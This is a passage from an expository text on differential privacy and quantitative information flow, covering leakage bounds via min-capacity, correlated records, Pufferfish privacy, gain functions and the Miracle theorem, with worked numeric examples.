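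Barthe and Köpf improved on the simple bound but noted that their result was still not tight in general. They also showed that any bound must depend on the size of the database, by constructing for every u an ε-differentially private channel that leaks u·log₂(2e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) bits, which grows without limit as people join. They suspected that this was the maximum but left the question open. In *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage*, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) independently arrived at the same formula and proved that it was the maximum, for any v and every prior. The method of averaging over graph symmetries comes from their companion paper, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011).

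The maximum leakage is proportional to u, so keeping it at a fixed number of bits would require ε to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/u, making ε too small for useful statistics.

### Mechanisms with few outputs

The mechanism that reaches the bound publishes a noisy copy of the entire database. Most statistical releases reveal far less information. In the earlier example of a study that publishes how many of 10,000 people have a disease, with ε = 0.1, the theorem bounds the leakage at 703 bits. An exact count has 10,001 possible values, so even without noise it would leak at most log₂10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits. Adding noise to the count is post-processing and cannot increase the leakage.

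The actual maximum is lower still. Suppose the study adds *geometric noise*, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise, in which each further step from the true count multiplies the probability by e^(−ε). If the study reports any result below 0 as 0 and any above 10,000 as 10,000, the column maxima sum to about 501. The min-capacity is then about 9.0 bits, or 1/78 of the theorem's bound.

Alvim and colleagues give a tighter bound for mechanisms with a limited number r of possible outputs. If ℓ is the largest whole number for which v^ℓ ≤ r, then

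leakage ≤ log₂( r·e^(εu) / ((v − 1 + e^ε)^ℓ − e^(εℓ) + e^(εu)) ).

When r = v^u, this is the original theorem. When r = v, it simplifies to log₂(v·e^(εu)/(v − 1 + e^(εu))), which has a short proof. Consider the row in which some output reaches its column maximum. By the distance rule, every other output has a probability in that row of at least e^(−εu) times its own maximum. The row sums to 1, so this output's maximum plus e^(−εu) times the sum of the other maxima is at most 1. Adding up these inequalities for all r outputs gives

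(sum of column maxima) · (1 + (r − 1)·e^(−εu)) ≤ r,

and setting r = v gives the simplified bound.

For a yes-or-no output about ten people with yes-or-no records, at ε = 0.1, the new formula lowers the limit from 0.70 bits to 0.55. For 100 people, it lowers the limit from 7.0 bits to just under 1. Most of the improvement for 100 people doesn't depend on differential privacy, because any mechanism with two outputs leaks at most one bit. The new formula helps mainly when εu is small, since otherwise the limit from counting the outputs is nearly as tight.

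### Less symmetric databases

The averaging step in the proof relies on the adjacency graph of databases looking the same from every point, and some variants of differential privacy lack this symmetry. In *Blowfish privacy*, a framework by He and colleagues, the data holder sets a policy specifying which pairs of values an observer should find hard to tell apart. A policy on age, for example, might protect only differences of up to five years. The holder can then publish with less noise at the same ε, but an observer may be able to tell a 30-year-old from a 70-year-old. A policy can also exclude databases that contradict publicly known facts. Edwards and colleagues show that such policies can produce any adjacency graph.

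Their bound depends on the graph's *connected components*, which are the groups of databases that chains of adjacent databases link together. The *diameter* of a component is the largest number of steps between two of its members. If there are q components with diameters d₁, …, d_q, then for every prior

leakage ≤ log₂( e^(εd₁) + … + e^(εd_q) ).

Edwards and colleagues prove this by averaging over the graph's symmetries, but a more direct argument starts by choosing one row from each component. Each column's maximum lies in a row of some component, and is at most e^(εd) times the entry in the same column of that component's chosen row, where d is the component's diameter. The entries in each chosen row sum to 1, so each component contributes at most e^(εd) to the sum of the column maxima.

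For ordinary differential privacy there is one component with diameter u, so the formula gives the simple bound of Barthe and Köpf. This bound is looser than one that uses symmetry, and the gap can be larger under other policies. Suppose each record is an hour of the day, and the policy protects only neighbouring hours. The 24 values form a ring with diameter 12, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is 1.73 bits per person. Because a ring is symmetric, the proof for ordinary databases also works here if we change the number of values at each distance, and it gives a bound of 0.78 bits. If the policy protected every pair of hours, the bound would be 0.14 bits.

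Edwards and colleagues call their bound tight because they found examples whose leakage approaches it. In these examples the graph has several components, and as ε shrinks to zero, the only information still leaked is which component contains the database. When the graph is connected, the bound can be far from tight, as in the ring example.

### Low leakage does not imply a small ε

The theorem works in only one direction, since a mechanism with low min-capacity need not be differentially private. Suppose a mechanism outputs A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.999 on one database, and always outputs B on an adjacent one. The ratio of 0.001 to 0 is infinite, so the mechanism is not differentially private for any finite ε. But the column maxima are 0.001 and 1, so the min-capacity is only log₂1.001 ≈ 0.0014 bits. An adversary who considers the two databases equally likely guesses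 right 50.05% of the time after seeing the output. In their 2011 paper on the trade-off, Alvim and colleagues attribute the failure to an output so rare that it hardly affects an average.

Even rare disclosures can do real harm in a large database. For yes-or-no records, a mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000 leaks at most 0.0014 bits per person. Randomised response at ε = 0.002, in which people tell the truth with probability 50.05%, has the same limit. With a million people, either mechanism can leak about 1,442 bits in total. But the first publishes the true records of about a thousand people, while the second leaves everyone's answer almost as uncertain as before.

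A mechanism can have infinite ε and a small min-capacity even without unusually rare outputs. An example adapted from the 2010 report by Alvim and colleagues, with one of its small probabilities set to zero, has 1,000 databases and 1,000 outputs. Output i never occurs on database i and has probability 1/999 on each of the others. Every output rules out one database with certainty, so ε is again infinite. The column maxima sum to 1,000/999, so the min-capacity is again about 0.0014 bits. If all the databases are equally likely at first, all the outputs are equally likely too, and each raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/1,000 to 1/999. Ruling out one unlikely database is a large change in terms of probability ratios, but it hardly helps someone guess the right one.

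Leakage measured under a single prior is even less informative about ε. If the adversary considers some database nearly impossible, a mechanism can behave very differently on it without changing the adversary's best guess. Alvim and colleagues give an example of such a mechanism, whose leakage approaches zero as the prior probability of one database approaches zero, however large ε is.

A small min-capacity does limit the *difference* between output probabilities. If it is c bits, the probabilities of any set of outputs on any two databases differ by at most 2^c − 1. This is because the column maxima for two rows alone sum to 1 plus the largest such difference, and adding rows cannot lower the maxima. At 0.0014 bits, the difference is at most 0.001. The record-publishing mechanism meets this guarantee for each person.

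### The same limit applied to accuracy

Alvim and colleagues also use their method to bound how accurate a differentially private answer can be. They consider mechanisms that compute the true answer to a query and then add noise that depends only on that answer. An analyst sees the noisy answer and guesses the true one. The mechanism's *utility* is the probability that this guess is exactly right.

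Two answers count as adjacent if two adjacent databases can produce them. The noise step is then an ε-differentially private channel in its own right, with the true answers as its secrets. If the graph of answers has enough symmetry for the averaging step, and all answers are equally likely beforehand, the rest of the proof gives

utility ≤ 1 / (the sum, over all distances d, of n_d·e^(−εd)),

where n_d is the number of answers d steps away from a given one. To reach this limit, the noise should make each answer less probable by a factor of e^ε for every step it is from the truth. This is a form of the *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar designed for queries whose answers are not numbers.

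Alvim and colleagues consider an election database queried for which of six cities cast the most votes for a candidate. In a close race, changing one ballot can change the answer from any city to any other, so all six answers are adjacent. At ε = ln 2, the best mechanism names the right city with probability 1/(1 + 5/2) = 2/7, or about 0.2857, which is the maximum utility, and names each of the others with probability 1/7. Guessing without any data would succeed with probability 1/6.

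Geometric noise, by comparison, requires the cities to be arranged in a line from A to F. A and F are adjacent too, so the probabilities can change by a factor of at most 2 over all five steps, or about 1.15 per step. Much of the noise then lands at the two ends of the line, and the utility is 0.2243. The best mechanism's six column maxima are 2/7 each, so it leaks at most log₂(12/7) ≈ 0.78 bits about the ballots as a whole, however many people voted.

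Geometric noise is more accurate than Alvim and colleagues' construction when the possible answers form a line. If a query counts how many of five voters chose the candidate, the possible answers run from 0 to 5, and only consecutive numbers are adjacent. This line is not symmetric, because each end has only one neighbour. Alvim and colleagues can still apply their construction by treating 0 and 5 as adjacent, which turns the line into a ring, but the extra requirement reduces accuracy. At ε = ln 2, the ring mechanism has a utility of 8/21 ≈ 0.38, compared with 4/9 ≈ 0.44 for geometric noise. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan had already proved that geometric noise is optimal for counts.

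The accuracy limit applies less widely than the leakage theorem. Many queries produce graphs without the symmetry it requires. It also assumes that all answers are equally likely, which matters because utility is the final chance of success rather than a ratio. Utility counts only exact guesses as successes, which suits a query that returns a city better than one that returns a count, since a count that is off by one is usually almost as useful as the true count.

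## How much can it leak about one person?

Suppose an adversary knows every record in a database except Alice's. If her record can take v values, there are v possible databases, and any two of them are adjacent. The channel from her record to the output has v rows, and any two entries in the same column differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

The distance rule's simple bound for a whole database of u people also applies to one person, with u = 1. The leakage about Alice is at most log₂(e^ε), or about 1.44ε bits, under any prior.

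Alvim and colleagues proved a tighter bound:

leakage about one record ≤ log₂( v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

They derive it from the same graph argument as their bound for whole databases, but for a single record it is enough to add up the table. If a column's maximum is M, each of its other v − 1 entries is at least M·e^(−ε), so the column sums to at least M·(1 + (v − 1)·e^(−ε)). The v rows sum to 1 each, so all the entries together sum to v. Hence

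(sum of column maxima) · (1 + (v − 1)·e^(−ε)) ≤ v,

and rearranging gives the result. Randomised response attains it.

The bound does not depend on how many people are in the database or what their records contain. For a yes-or-no record at ε = 0.1, it is 0.07 bits, whether the database holds ten people or ten million. The bound for a whole database of u people is u times as large.

Alvim and colleagues give the example of a disease register in which each person is affected, not affected or absent, so v = 3. At ε = 1.35, the simple bound is about 1.95 bits and the tight one about 0.98. Under the simple bound, an adversary's chance of guessing correctly could grow by a factor of 3.86, which doesn't restrict an adversary who starts at one in three. Under the tight bound, that chance can rise to at most about 66%. The difference matters only when a record has few possible values. For a birthday,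 with 365 values, both bounds are about 0.144 bits at ε = 0.1.

### What the adversary already knew

These bounds limit how much the output improves the adversary's chance of success, not the chance itself. At ε = 0.1, an adversary with a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no record can get to at most 52.5%. An adversary who is already 99% sure of Alice's record, perhaps because her doctor disclosed it, stays at 99%, so the leakage is zero even though her secret is already out. As with whole databases, limiting the final chance would require an assumption about the prior.

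Other people's records can be part of that prior knowledge. Suppose Alice and her identical twin are both in the database, and an adversary wants to know whether Alice carries a certain gene. An adversary who knows every record but Alice's can infer the answer from her twin's before the mechanism runs. The leakage about her is then zero for every mechanism, even one that prints the whole database. The one-record bound assumes this adversary, so it does not cover someone who knows less and could learn about Alice through her twin.

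### Dalenius's demand

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a guarantee that would cover such indirect routes too. Under it, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that a useful database cannot meet this demand in general. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gave an extended version of the proof.

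Their illustration treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but combined with the published average it gives the exact figure. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

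The proof generalizes this. A database is useful only if it answers some questions whose answers people cannot predict. Someone who has seen the data can use those answers as a *one-time pad*, a random key that completely hides a message from anyone who lacks it. Suppose a drug trial is equally likely to succeed or fail, and an insider tells the adversary that Alice carries the gene if and only if the drug works. If the adversary previously gave her a 50% chance of carrying it, the tip doesn't change that estimate. When the trial's result comes out, the adversary learns whether she carries the gene.

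For a longer secret y, a string of ℓ bits, the insider feeds the useful answers w into a *randomness extractor*, a function that turns an unpredictable but uneven source into almost uniform random bits. The output is a string r of the same length as y. The tip consists of the extractor's settings and a copy of y with each bit flipped where r has a 1. Anyone who learns w from the database can recompute r and undo the flips, but to anyone else the altered copy looks almost random. This works if the answers have slightly more than 3ℓ bits of min-entropy.

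Adding noise to the answers does not avoid the problem. If the published answers are close to the true ones, the insider can add information based on an error-correcting code, which lets the adversary recover the same r from the noisy answers. The answers must be somewhat more unpredictable than without noise, but the attack also works against differentially private mechanisms.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, since the theorem needs only one piece of outside information, chosen by an insider who knows the secret. They also ask why encryption can meet a very similar demand. An encrypted message is useful only to the recipient because the eavesdropper lacks the key. A database has no such key, because the analyst it is supposed to inform may also be the adversary. Differential privacy compares the outputs with and without Alice's record, instead of Dalenius's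 comparison between access and no access to the database. This is why Tschantz and colleagues could read it as a limit on what her record causes.

### Ten relatives

No insider is needed when records in the same database are informative about each other. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this objection in 2011. Their example is a medical database in which Bob's data match those of many other patients, as Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues describe it in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. Laplace noise large enough to hide one record may not hide a fact that appears in all the matching records.

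Suppose ten relatives always share a yes-or-no trait, and a count of people with the trait is published with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The adversary knows every record outside the family and thinks it equally likely that all ten relatives have the trait or that none do. The two possible databases differ in ten records, so the distance rule allows the probabilities of an output to differ by a factor of up to e^(10 × 0.1) = e ≈ 2.72. The adversary's confidence about any one relative can therefore rise from 50% to at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%. If the other nine records had been unrelated to that person's, the limit would have been 52.5%.

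The higher figure is common. The published count shifts the adversary's odds by the full factor of e whenever it falls outside the two possible true counts, which happens about 68% of the time. Over all outputs, the adversary guesses right 70% of the time. With fifty such relatives and the same ε, the maximum would be 99.3%.

If the records are independent, the one-record bound holds even when the adversary doesn't know the other records. It fails for the relatives, as with Ada and Byron, because one person's record changes the probabilities of the others.

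Correlation can also come from earlier publications. Lecture slides from Duke University (2012) give the example of tables with exact counts already released. Suppose a hospital group with 10,000 wards publishes the exact differences between the wards' patient counts, then publishes every ward's count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. Each noisy count, adjusted by the known difference, gives a separate estimate of the count in ward 1. One estimate is typically off by about 14, but the average of all 10,000 is off by about 0.14, so rounding it almost always gives the exact count.

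### Measuring the damage

The severity of the problem depends on how closely the records are related. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, measure it by the change in an adversary's odds. A mechanism satisfies *ν-inferential privacy* for a person if no output multiplies the odds between two possible values of that person's record by more than e^ν. This compares the adversary's beliefs before and after seeing the output, as Dalenius wanted, but for a stated set of prior beliefs. If records are independent, ν is at most ε. For identical twins it can be 2ε, and for n people with identical records it can be nε, as with the family, where n = 10.

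Most relatives' records are not identical, so Ghosh and Kleinberg consider a database of Zeus and his descendants, in which each child matches the parent with some probability p above one half. They ask whether a few close relatives or many distant ones would reveal more about Zeus. Suppose p is 75%, ε is 0.1, and the adversary starts at 50% confidence. With one child in the database, ν is about 0.15, and the adversary's confidence about Zeus can reach 53.7%. With ten children, ν is about 0.6, and the confidence can reach 65%. Ten loosely related records therefore expose Zeus far more than one perfect copy, which gives only ν = 0.2.

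Ghosh and Kleinberg prove a general limit for weak correlations. They describe these with an *influence matrix*, a table of how strongly each person's record depends on each other person's. If every row of this table sums to at most 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. For instance, if no row sums to more than one half, ν is at most 4ε. As the row sums approach 1, the ratio of ν to ε can grow without limit, and small changes in the strength of the correlations can then have very large effects. When records are positively related, in a sense they define, even a plain sum with Laplace noise is as bad as any mechanism with the same ε.

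### Is it a violation?

One reply is that the adversary has learned something true about the world, and that Alice has no right to prevent it. Bassily, Groce and colleagues, in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (2013), start from the premise that learning a fact about a population, such as a link between smoking and cancer, does not violate anyone's privacy. Finding such facts is the main purpose of many studies. Bassily and colleagues also find it odd to call something a violation of a person's privacy if it happens whether or not that person takes part.

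They therefore compare the adversary's beliefs after an analysis of the full database with those after an analysis without the person's record. If one of the ten relatives withdraws, the remaining nine still allow a factor of e^0.9, so the adversary's confidence can reach 71%. By this standard, one person's participation accounts for the rise from 71% to 73%, and the other 21 percentage points are not a violation of that person's privacy.

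This is convincing for smokers, a group of millions about whom the public has good reason to learn, but less so for a family of ten. "This family carries the gene" is a general fact only in the sense that it concerns more than one person, and no medical study needs to publish it. Saeidian and colleagues try a different distinction. They use a before-and-after measure called pointwise maximal leakage, and would allow the release of features that someone who knew the population's true distribution could already predict, while protecting features with high min-entropy.

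Comparing the worlds with and without a record also has a weakness when the definition makes assumptions about the data. Bassily and colleagues relax differential privacy by requiring the two worlds to look alike only for certain plausible distributions of databases, so that a company could publish an exact average if no realistic adversary knew enough to exploit it. Their definition requires a *simulator* that never sees Alice's record to produce nearly the same output as the real mechanism. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis by Damien Desfontaines, points out that strong correlations make this requirement too easy to meet. If relatives' records always match, the simulator can copy Alice's missing record from her brother's, so a mechanism that publishes the entire database counts as private. Ordinary differential privacy rules out such a mechanism because it has to hold for every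 possible database, including ones in which the relatives' records differ.

### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, took the opposite course and put the correlations into the definition. Their framework lets experts in a particular field write a privacy definition that suits their data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out its three ingredients:

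- a set of secrets, which are facts about the database that someone might want to hide;
- a set of pairs of secrets that an observer should find hard to tell apart, such as "Alice has the trait" and "Alice does not";
- a set of probability distributions over databases, each representing beliefs that an adversary might hold.

A mechanism M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every distribution θ in the set, every pair of secrets s and s′ that are possible under θ, and every output o,

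Pr[M(X) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = o | s′, θ].

X is a database drawn at random from θ, so the probabilities reflect both the mechanism's noise and the uncertainty about everyone else's records. If individual records are the secrets and all the distributions treat them as independent, this is the same as ε-differential privacy, according to the survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021).

For the ten relatives, the definition brings the adversary's maximum confidence back down to 52.5%, but it requires more noise. Whether Alice has the trait now changes the count by 10 instead of 1, so the scale of the Laplace noise must rise from 10 to 100. That much noise is tolerable in a study with thousands of cases but too much for a study of 200 people.

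A simpler remedy is to protect each group as a block, as if all its members' records could change together. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes this as effective but unmanageably noisy as groups grow. Pufferfish can account for how strong the correlations are. Protecting Zeus and his ten children as a block at ε = 0.1 would require noise of scale 110, while a Pufferfish definition with the 75% matching rule needs only about 60.

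The data holder has to choose the distributions, and the guarantee covers only those. The data holder can't include every conceivable distribution, because some would make all n people in the database identical. Protecting against those would take about n times as much noise, enough to hide any statistic about them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala had already proved a version of this in 2011, as their "no free lunch" theorem.

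Bassily and colleagues object that Pufferfish brings back Dalenius's problem. In their example, every record in a population lies close to an unknown constant, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a mechanism announces the constant. Pufferfish counts this as a violation of everyone's privacy because it reveals each record's approximate value, even for people whose data the analyst never used. If the adversary already knows the constant, the same mechanism satisfies Pufferfish. An adversary who knows more can therefore be easier to protect against. This is awkward for a definition of privacy, but it follows from measuring changes in belief.

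### A bound that holds for any correlation

Min-capacity bounds leakage without requiring a list of plausible correlations. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), consider a channel C that takes a secret Y and produces an output Z. An adversary wants to learn a different secret X, which is not an input to C, and knows how X and Y are related. The paper proves that the leakage about X is at most the min-capacity of C, whatever that relationship is.

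For an adversary with one guess, the proof takes a few lines. Write p(x, y) for the joint probability of the two secrets. After seeing the output, the adversary is right with probability

V(X|Z) = the sum, over all outputs z, of the largest value over x of Σ_y p(x, y)·C(z|y).

Replacing each C(z|y) with the largest entry in column z can only increase this. The column maximum then factors out of the inner sum, leaving the largest value of Σ_y p(x, y), which is V(X). So V(X|Z) is at most V(X) times the sum of the column maxima, and the logarithm of that sum is the min-capacity.

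The insider's tip about Alice shows that the limit can be reached. If the drug trial, like the coin-flip survey, reports its true result with probability 3/4, its min-capacity is 0.585 bits. The tip raises the adversary's chance of being right about Alice's gene from 50% to 75%, an increase of exactly 0.585 bits. Dwork and Naor's construction can redirect a channel's leakage towards almost any secret, but it cannot increase the leakage. For the ten relatives, the noisy count has a min-capacity of about 0.57 bits for the family's records, which allows an average success rate of at most 74%, compared with the actual 70%.

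In larger databases the limit is often too loose to help with a yes-or-no trait. The noisy count of 10,000 people from the previous section has a min-capacity of 9.0 bits, but no mechanism can leak more than one bit about such a trait. The limit is more useful for secrets with many values. If someone's genetic profile is equally likely to be any of a million, a limit of 9.0 bits means that an adversary's chance of guessing it can rise from one in a million to at most about one in 2,000. This holds even for correlations that nobody has discovered yet. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but less so once researchers link diet to some disease.

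## What do gain functions add to a leakage number?

Min-entropy leakage describes an adversary who wants the entire secret, but many adversaries would be satisfied with part of it. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system stores a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. A program picks a user at random and publishes that user's name and password. The secret is the full list of passwords, which is 10,000 bits long. The program raises the chance of guessing the list from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, so it leaks 10 bits. The adversary still has practically no chance of guessing the whole list, but can now log in to one user's account.

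An adversary who will accept any account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success before the program runs and is certain to succeed afterwards. The chance again grows by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is again 10 bits. A leakage of 10 bits can therefore describe either a harmless change or a disastrous one.

Suppose another program publishes the first bit of each of ten users' passwords. It also leaks 10 bits about the list, but it raises the chance of getting into an account only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, which is 1 bit. Min-entropy leakage is the same for both programs, so telling them apart requires a measure that accounts for what the adversary wants.

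### Defining the adversary's goal

A *gain function* g(w, x) is a table of what the adversary gains from taking action w when the secret is x. The actions can be guesses at the secret, but they can also be anything else the adversary might do. Before seeing any output, the adversary picks the action with the highest expected gain. This is the *prior g-vulnerability*:

V_g(X) = the largest value, over all actions w, of Σ_x π(x) g(w, x).

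After seeing an output, the adversary can pick a different action. Averaging over the outputs gives the *posterior g-vulnerability*:

V_g(X|Y) = the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest value, over all actions w, of Σ_x π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x).

The *g-leakage* is log₂(V_g(X|Y)/V_g(X)). If the actions are the possible secrets, and the gain is 1 for choosing the actual secret and 0 otherwise, g-vulnerability is ordinary vulnerability and g-leakage is min-entropy leakage.

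For the adversary who wants any account, an action is a pair of a user and a password, and the gain is 1 if that user has that password. An adversary who wants Alice's account can guess only her password. The program that publishes a random user's password raises this adversary's chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 506, because it usually picks someone else.

The next table shows four goals for a single channel. A respondent's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The respondent reports it by randomised response at ε = 3, which gives the true age with probability 16.9% and each of the other 99 ages with probability 0.84%.

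| Adversary's goal | Available actions | Chance before | Chance after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age in one try | name an age | 1% | 16.9% | 16.9 |
| Exact age in three tries | name a set of three ages | 3% | 18.5% | 6.2 |
| Age to within five years | name an age | 11% | 25.3% | 2.3 |
| Whether the age is under 50 | say "under" or "over" | 50% | 58.0% | 1.16 |

In every row the gain is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but gains can also take values in between, for example to reward closer guesses more. Negative gains can represent penalties for mistakes.

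### One bound for every goal

There are endless possible goals, and a data holder can't check them all. Fortunately, the largest factor in the table, 16.9, is also the sum of the channel's column maxima, and no goal without penalties can exceed it. In general, for every prior and every gain function with no negative values, g-leakage is at most min-capacity. Alvim and colleagues call this the *Miracle theorem*. Its proof takes two lines:

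V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x)

≤ Σ_y (the largest entry in column y) · max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x) = (the sum of the column maxima) · V_g(X).

The inequality uses the same step as the bound on leakage through correlated secrets. Replacing each p(y|x) with the largest entry in its column can only increase a sum of non-negative terms.

When Alvim and colleagues published their bounds for differential privacy in 2011, they left more general gain functions to future work. The Miracle theorem extends their leakage bounds at once. For one person's record with v possible values, no adversary's expected gain can grow by more than the factor

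v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε),

whatever the adversary wants. As with the bound for guessing, the adversary must either know the other records already or consider them independent of this one.

Suppose an advertiser chooses which of two adverts to show Alice and earns $2.00 on average without any data about her. A mechanism with ε = 0.1 then publishes a result that depends on her yes-or-no record. For a record with two possible values the factor is 1.05, so the advertiser can earn at most $2.10 on average after seeing the result. If her record had very many possible values, the limit would be close to e^0.1 times $2.00, or $2.21. The same limits apply if the income depends on whether Alice buys something rather than on the record itself. In that case, g(w, x) is the average income from showing advert w to people with record x.

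These limits apply to averages over all outputs. A single revealing output can help the adversary more. In the coin-flip survey, a "yes" report raises a 10% suspicion to 25%, a factor of 2.5, although the average gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5. The limit for a single output y is e^ε, which is 3 in the survey. The overall probability p(y) is an average of the entries in column y, and each entry is at least e^(−ε) times the largest, so p(y) is too. Therefore p(x|y) = π(x) p(y|x)/p(y) is at most e^ε·π(x). Since no probability grows by more than a factor of e^ε, no expected gain does either, provided that gains are not negative. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes e^ε as the capacity for adversaries judged by their best output, and the sum of column maxima as the capacity for those judged by their average.

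Gonze and colleagues study *local* differential privacy, in which people randomise their own data before sending it to a company, as in some systems that Google and Apple have used. Researchers often test such systems with *data reconstruction attacks*, which try to guess each person's true value from the randomised report. Gonze and colleagues show that the success rate of these attacks is the posterior vulnerability under a uniform prior. With k equally likely values, it equals the sum of the column maxima divided by k. In the age example this is 16.9/100, as in the table's first row. If the attack tested is the best possible one, its success rate can therefore be used to calculate the limit for every other goal.

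### Who reaches the bound?

Leakage always reaches the min-capacity bound when the prior is uniform and the adversary makes one guess. Alvim and colleagues also prove that, for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, some gain function makes the leakage reach this bound, even if the output doesn't help the adversary guess the secret in one try.

Their example is a test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of people without cancer. One person in 125 has cancer. Even after a positive result, "no cancer" remains the better guess because false alarms far outnumber true ones, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. If a correct guess of "cancer" is worth 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" is worth only 1/124, either guess has an expected gain of 0.008 before the test. After the test, the adversary guesses what the result indicates and gains 0.01464 on average,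 which is 1.83 times as much. This factor is the sum of the column maxima, 0.90 and 0.93.

The method is to make the reward for each secret inversely proportional to its prior probability. A bookmaker who offers fair odds pays out this way. A $1 bet on cancer would return $125, and a $1 bet on no cancer would return about $1.01. Without the test, every bet returns $1 on average. Someone who sees the test result before choosing a bet gets back $1.83 on average. Min-capacity is the logarithm of the average return on a $1 bet at fair odds, placed after seeing the output. That return stays at $1 only under noninterference.

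In the cancer test, a leakage of zero means only that the result does not help someone guess the diagnosis when both kinds of mistake count equally. The result would still help an employer who cared much more about identifying sick applicants than healthy ones, so a leakage of zero is not enough to show that releasing it is safe.

### When the adversary can lose

The Miracle theorem can fail if some gains are negative, because replacing p(y|x) with a larger number makes the negative terms more negative. The total may then decrease, so the inequality no longer follows.

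Suppose an insurer earns $260 on a policy if Alice is healthy and loses $1,000 if she is ill, and it puts the chance of illness at 20%. Its expected profit from selling the policy is 0.8 × $260 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $8. Alice then answers a question about her health by randomised response at ε = 0.1, so her answer is true with probability 52.5%. The insurer sees the answer and sells only if it is "healthy", because selling after "ill" would lose money on average. Its expected profit rises from $8 to about $14.20, a factor of 1.77, when the theorem would have allowed only 1.05.

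The factor is large because $8 is a small difference between a large gain and a large loss. Alvim and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount to every gain for a particular secret, whatever the action, changes the prior and posterior g-vulnerability by the same amount. Suppose someone pays the insurer $1,000 whenever Alice is ill, whether or not she has a policy. This adds $200 to the insurer's expected gain both before and after it sees the answer. None of its gains are now negative, so the theorem applies again, and the expected gain can grow from $208 to at most about $218.40. The insurer's original profit can therefore rise by at most about $10.40. When losses are possible, the theorem can still limit the increase in dollars, though not the ratio.

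*A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) allows losses if the adversary's best expected gain is never negative. That condition keeps the ratio meaningful but does not guarantee that the Miracle theorem holds. The insurer meets the condition because it can always refuse to sell, for a gain of zero.

The theorem also limits only the gain of the party that sees the output and acts on it. The insurer would have sold Alice a policy if it had not seen her answer, but it now refuses her with probability 48.5%. A limit on the insurer's profit does not measure her loss.

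### Ratios and differences

*Additive leakage* is the difference between posterior and prior g-vulnerability, V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X). It distinguishes the two goals in the password example, which have the same ratio of posterior to prior g-vulnerability. The g-vulnerability rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990 for guessing the whole list, a negligible increase of less than 2^−9990, and from 1/1,024 to 1 for guessing any one account's password, an increase of about 0.999.

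If gains are measured in money, the additive leakage is how much the output is worth to the adversary. The insurer's expected profit rises by about $6.20, so it would pay up to that amount for Alice's answer. Alvim and colleagues point out that an adversary can compare this figure with the cost of an attack to decide whether to carry it out. A ratio is not enough for that decision, because doubling an expected gain of one cent adds only one cent.

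Differences can also mislead. A rise in the chance of success from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than one from 0.4 to 0.7, yet the additive leakage is 0.3 in both cases. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that leakage is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. For a given prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference rank any two channels the same way. The prior g-vulnerability is the same for both channels, so the one with the higher posterior g-vulnerability leaks more by either measure.

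Additive leakage also includes mutual information, the measure that Smith criticised. It is the additive leakage for a forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible secret and is scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. The score is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and negative otherwise. The forecaster's best strategy is to report their honest probabilities, which gives an expected score of minus the Shannon entropy. Mutual information is therefore the amount by which seeing the output improves the forecaster's score on average. Smith's objection holds for an adversary who gets one guess at a password, but mutual information is the right measure for someone whose reward depends on the quality of a forecast.

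The worst case is harder to calculate for differences than for ratios. For one guess at the secret, the largest difference occurs when some set of secrets is equally likely and the rest are impossible, but 100 secrets have about 10³⁰ such sets. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the largest difference reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for large channels. When the prior is known but the goal is not, their method finds the largest difference over all gain functions in which each action's gains vary by at most 1, in time proportional to the size of the table.

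### Maximal leakage

Information theorists also arrived at min-capacity, but they started from side channels, such as the timing of network packets (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, 2019). When someone types a password into a remote machine over SSH, each keystroke travels in its own packet. An eavesdropper can't read the packets but can see when they are sent, and the gaps between them depend on which keys the person pressed.

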